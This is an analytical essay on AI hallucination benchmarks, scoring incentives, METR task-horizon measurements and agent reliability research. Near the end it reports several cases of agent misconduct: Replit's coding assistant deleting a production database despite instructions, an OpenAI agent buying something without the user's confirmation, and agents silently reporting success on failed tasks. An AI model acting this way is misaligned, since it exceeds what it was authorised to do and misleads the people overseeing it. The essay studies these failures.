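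The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, even though o3 got more questions right. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. The rate would then have risen mostly because o3 answered more often, a difference much like the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The smaller o4-mini seems to have had less knowledge than o3 but answered just as readily.

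Later figures from developers don't continue this series. OpenAI published hallucination rates for GPT-5 and other models of its time on three tests of long answers, with web browsing turned off. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the test. Such tests check the many separate claims in each answer, and most of those claims are usually easy, so a 1% rate on them can't be compared with an 11% rate on AA-Omniscience.

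In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that the model's error rate on an internal OpenAI benchmark was 16.7%, down from 53.6% for the previous Terra model. PYMNTS doesn't specify the kind of error, but Blake calls them factual errors and adds that the new figure applies when the model reasons only briefly.

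It is unclear what caused the reported drop of more than two thirds. If the benchmark doesn't count an abstention as an error, the new model could have achieved the whole improvement by declining more questions. We would need the share of correct answers to rule that out. The test is also internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it or check whether the company chose it because the new model does well on it.

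### Knowledge, search or changed incentives?

The models took AA-Omniscience without tools, so search can't explain their progress on it. Greater knowledge clearly explains part of that progress, since the best accuracy rose from 39% at the test's launch to 67% in September 2026 on the same version. A model with more knowledge has fewer questions to guess on. Greater knowledge accounts for almost all of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement. The model was far more accurate than earlier ones, but its hallucination rate of 88% was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

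Around March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 55%. Their net scores were 16 and 33, so wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to 22%. Abstentions and partially correct answers took their place. When Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about half the time, compared with about nine times in ten for Gemini 3 Pro. This is strong evidence that a model's hallucination rate doesn't depend on its knowledge alone.

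The result is weaker evidence about why the model changed. Google may have rewarded abstention in training, as Wei and colleagues did in TruthRL with much the same effect. Google may also have made the model better at following instructions, including the instruction in the AA-Omniscience prompt to answer only when confident. In that case, the model might guess as often as before when a user gives no such instruction.

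One informal result suggests that the improvement was limited. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the new model's hallucination rate had fallen by 38 percentage points. But in The Decoder's own fact-checking test, the model verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder described its results as initial, and the test measures how well a model checks claims rather than whether it declines to answer.

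The incentives changed during this period. When Jackson and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, the overall index from Artificial Analysis combined ten tests, and AA-Omniscience wasn't one of them. It had been added by April 2026. In the current index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, replacing an abstention with a guess now raises the index only if the guess is more than about 58% likely to be right, whereas any chance above zero would be enough if only accuracy were graded.

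The formula can give models that guess a lot no credit for an extra right answer. Suppose that Fable 5.1 gave a right answer to one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise by 1 point, but the number of questions it didn't get right would fall from 32 to 31. Its 22 errors would then be 71% of those questions instead of 69%, and this higher hallucination rate would cancel out the gain in accuracy. Using the net score in the index would avoid this problem.

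Artificial Analysis has also changed how it grades Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that isn't part of the index. A document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination now gets no credit.

Kalai and colleagues asked for reforms like these, and hallucination rates fell for some models around the same time. But the results differed widely even though every company faced the same index. In November 2026, Fable 5.1 guessed on about two thirds of the questions it couldn't get right, while Carbon guessed on about one in nine. Only 5% of the index depends directly on the hallucination rate, so a company could easily decide that other improvements are worth more. To find out how much the new scoring mattered, we would need to know how Google and Anthropic chose between versions of their models before release.

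## Which view predicts that reliability will lag peak capability?

Recalling a fact takes a model one step, but much of the debate about how fast AI is improving concerns agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing software or rebooking a flight. Some agents can now do work that would take a skilled person a whole day, but they don't succeed every time, and researchers disagree about what this implies for AI progress.

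In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen rapidly. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this could be one reason why AI hasn't affected jobs as rapidly as people expected artificial general intelligence to. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* uses their findings to make the stronger claim that unreliability will limit AI's power to transform society well into the future.

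METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, instead expects the trend at higher levels of reliability to be similar to the trends at the two levels described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of regularly updated measurements. METR describes those two trends as very similar and sees no evidence that the growth is slowing.

### Three meanings of "lag"

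Suppose the best agent this year completes half of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, so almost any imperfect system has such a gap, which some people would call a lag. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, the tasks it completed half the time would be about 3.1 times as long as those it completed 80% of the time, however good it became.

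The claim about AI progress also requires reliability to improve more slowly than capability. Suppose this year's best agent completes half of all four-hour tasks and 80% of all half-hour tasks, and next year's completes half of all eight-hour tasks and 80% of all one-hour tasks. The gap between the two task lengths grows from 3.5 hours to 7, but both lengths double, so neither has improved faster. If reliability were improving more slowly, the ratio of the longer length to the shorter would rise.

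The lag can also be measured as a delay. In this example, the ratio of 8 equals three doublings. If both figures double once a year, agents will complete 80% of four-hour tasks three years after they first completed half of them. If the doubling time falls to four months, the delay falls to one year, even though the ratio hasn't changed.

### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction about lag | What would count against it |
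|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | None | Only a flaw in a proof, since no measured error rate could contradict it |
| The statistical bound | Slow gains on rarely mentioned facts without search, and few errors on regular patterns | A calibrated base model that errs on rare facts far less often than the singleton rate implies, or good models that keep making errors on regular patterns |
| The incentive view | A lag that lasts while headline scores reward guessing, and that can shrink quickly once they don't | Models that guess as often as before although developers now reward abstention, or models that stop guessing while only right answers earn credit |

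The diagonal proofs leave the frequency of errors open, so they imply nothing about a lag.

The statistical bound depends on the singleton rate, which falls slowly as the training data grow. Because an assistant can abstain, the bound implies that the number of obscure facts it gets right will grow slowly, but it need not give false answers at a high rate. Its knowledge of obscure facts would therefore lag behind its ability in other subjects. A model might write excellent code for years before it knows most people's birthdays, though it could look them up immediately with a search engine.

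According to the incentive view, the lag depends on what developers reward. Learning to abstain requires no new facts, so a model could improve a lot from one version to the next, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on Artificial Analysis's test of recall. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues expect further progress to depend as much on what researchers measure as on what they build. But a model can improve quickly only if it has some signal of when it is about to be wrong.

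### How long a task can agents complete?

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can do. It first estimates how long each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, would take a skilled person. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works, which is usually much shorter.

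METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both the 50% and 80% horizons. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model's 50% horizon only as at least 16 hours, because its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) had predicted about 16 hours from the model's scores on other tests. The 80% horizon is less certain. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary report, says only that it is over three hours.

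| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | At least 16 hours |
| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | Over 3 hours |
| Ratio | 10.7 | About 5 or more |
| Delay, if horizons double every 3.5 months | 12 months | About 8 months or more |
| Delay, if horizons double every 6.5 months | 22 months | About 16 months or more |

Both doubling times come from a METR (2026) note on the limits of its method. METR puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, but also reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, which implies a doubling every three and a half months.

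We can also use METR's dates to estimate the delay for tasks of about three hours. METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of nearly five hours in December, so the best 50% horizon passed three hours between those dates. By the following May, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of more than three hours. The delay was therefore between five and nine months.

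These figures show a gap and a delay, but they don't show that reliability improves more slowly than peak capability. Between the two Claude models, the 80% horizon grew more than sixfold. The 50% horizon grew faster only if it is above 32 hours for Mythos Preview, which METR can't check because it has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

### How far to trust the 80% horizon

The Opus 4.5 ratio of 10.7 looks more precise than it is. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who wrote the note on limits says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, those two values would give ratios of about 8 and 14.

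The researcher also calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model hasn't become worse at anything.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. In a post on the assumptions behind its curve, METR (2026) took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so the ratio between them dropped from roughly 11 to less than 5. The removed failures were real, and users will notice if an agent sometimes fails a five-minute task. But those failures also lower the curve's estimate of reliability on hour-long tasks.

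Errors in the estimated task lengths also exaggerate the gap. METR found that 80% of people's individual times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that correcting for such errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. This would reduce a ratio of 11 between the two horizons to a little over 6. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation also made the curves too flat.

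METR compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the best one used a single value of β for all models. The ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so if β is the same for every model, the two horizons must grow at the same rate. METR's finding that the two trends are similar is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since a difference is hard to detect with this method and so few tasks.

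Extending the trend to higher reliability is even harder. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds, but that number is unreliable because the curve fits poorly for very short tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, according to METR, and almost none could be faulty. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

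An agent with a 50% success rate can still be predictable on many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It lacks the capability to do the tasks it always fails. Only the mixed results show unreliability in the sense that the same agent might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

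### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure that kind of unreliability directly. They took four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and designed twelve measures for them.

| Property | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
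| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changes in data formats or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, including Gemini and Claude models. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

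Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of each task, and in some runs its tools failed 20% of the time. After finishing, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score averages the first three properties. Safety has a separate score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which combine both tests. The next table compares the agents with the lowest and highest accuracy.

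| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Discrimination is the probability that an agent is more confident about a random task it completed than about a random task it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent was much better calibrated than the least accurate one but no better at telling its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has sometimes worsened. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

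This is better evidence than METR's horizons that reliability improves more slowly than capability, but the size of the lag depends on how we measure improvement. In the table, the better agent's accuracy is 63 percentage points higher, while its reliability is only 0.16 higher. But the weaker agent's reliability was already much closer to its maximum than its accuracy was. The better agent has about three quarters fewer failures, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half as large. By this measure reliability still improved less, but the difference is much smaller.

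The definition of consistency can also make progress look slow. The score for repeated outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1. If a better agent succeeds three times out of five, its score is 0.04, and a perfect agent scores 1 again. So an agent that is starting to master a task will look less consistent than one that has no chance. This is presumably why the least accurate agent scored 0.80. (The first version of the study had an error that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The final version corrects it.)

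The measure of predictability has the opposite bias. It is based on the Brier score, so an agent that always reports complete certainty gets a score equal to its accuracy. The three most accurate agents had accuracies of 79% to 80% and predictability scores of 0.80 to 0.81. Some of the measured gains in reliability may therefore just be gains in accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. They agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. Two agents with 60% accuracy can be very different to work with. One might complete the same 60% of tasks every time, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The other might have a 60% chance of completing any task. Given five attempts at each task, it would almost always succeed at least once, but it would succeed all five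 times on only 8% of tasks.

They also say they could be wrong. Their trend, extended in a straight line, would have agents reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe this because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they think unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that, but their two tests can't settle the question.

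### Why honest abstention doesn't finish a task

When an assistant doesn't know someone's birthday, "I don't know" is the best answer it can give. An agent that stops halfway through rebooking a flight also avoids making a false claim, but it leaves the customer without the flight they need.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. The agent gets all 20 steps right in 0.97²⁰ of runs, or about 54%. If it never notices its errors, it also reports success in the other 46%, and somebody discovers the problem later.

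Suppose the agent catches its first error 80% of the time and stops to report it. It still completes 54% of runs, but silent failures fall from 46% to 9%. The table adds two variations.

| What the agent does about errors | Completes the task | Stops and says so | Fails silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never notices them | 54.4% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Catches the first error 80% of the time and stops | 54.4% | 36.5% | 9.1% |
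| Does the same, but also stops by mistake after 1% of correct steps | 44.5% | 47.1% | 8.4% |
| Catches 80% of all errors and fixes them | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% |

Catching errors leads to more finished work only if the agent or a person can fix them. Silent failures are slightly more common in the last row than in the second because the agent carries on after each repair and can then make an error it doesn't notice. Without repairs, completing 90% of runs would require an error rate of about 0.5% per step instead of 3%.

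The incentive view also applies to agents. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, and most agent tests report an average success rate. On such a test, an agent that stops and explains the problem scores the same as one that hides it, and an agent that sometimes stops by mistake scores ten points lower. If the test subtracted a point for each silent failure, the first three agents in the table would score about 9, 45 and 36 points per 100 runs, so the more cautious agents would score higher.

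If test designers introduced such a penalty and developers responded to it, silent failures should fall, possibly quite fast. The 80% horizon probably wouldn't rise much, because stopping and reporting that the task is unfinished still counts as a failure.

Even the fall in silent failures depends on discrimination. An agent with a discrimination score of 0.54 can't do what the second row assumes, since it would stop good runs almost as often as bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents could raise their accuracy on τ-bench by withholding the results they were least confident about. For most models, this worked no better than withholding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The confidence ratings came from a simple question after the task, though, and a classifier based on a model's internal state might do better.

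### Which failures the theories explain

Computability theory explains almost none of the failures in these tests, because tasks like rebooking a flight don't require an agent to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The statistical bound explains why a model without search doesn't know obscure facts, and why its knowledge of them improves slowly. It explains much less about agents that can look things up. Agents had a web browser on GAIA, yet their reliability improved less than on τ-bench, so facts missing from the training data are probably not the main obstacle. The bound's other prediction, that models make few errors on regular patterns, has mixed support. Most agents cope well when a tool fails or the data arrive in a new format. But on τ-bench the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund, although the correct amount follows from rules and arithmetic. Kalai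 and colleagues could attribute this to a poor model, but that explanation doesn't predict how quickly such errors will disappear.

The incentive view explains why an agent might report success when it has reason for doubt. All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, as we would expect if developers select for success rates alone. The view explains less clearly why calibration has improved noticeably while success rates remain the headline score. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers now deliberately train for calibration, but can't confirm it because companies don't publish their training methods. The improvement doesn't refute the incentive view, because an agent can learn to give an honest confidence rating when asked and still never stop a task on its own.

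Neither view explains why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random choice of words where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Neither view predicts that, on GAIA, rewording an instruction will make an agent fail but a broken tool usually won't.

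The views also don't cover actions that nobody authorized. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how an OpenAI agent made a purchase without asking the user to confirm. These agents may not have said anything false, so a test that rewards "I don't know" wouldn't necessarily have prevented either incident. The views apply better to the chatbot that gave New York businesses illegal advice, since it made false statements when it could have declined to answer.

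Much of the unreliability cited in debates about AI progress is therefore not hallucination. It may persist for a long time, as Rabanser and colleagues expect, or shrink as METR's time horizons lengthen. The proofs about hallucination give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.
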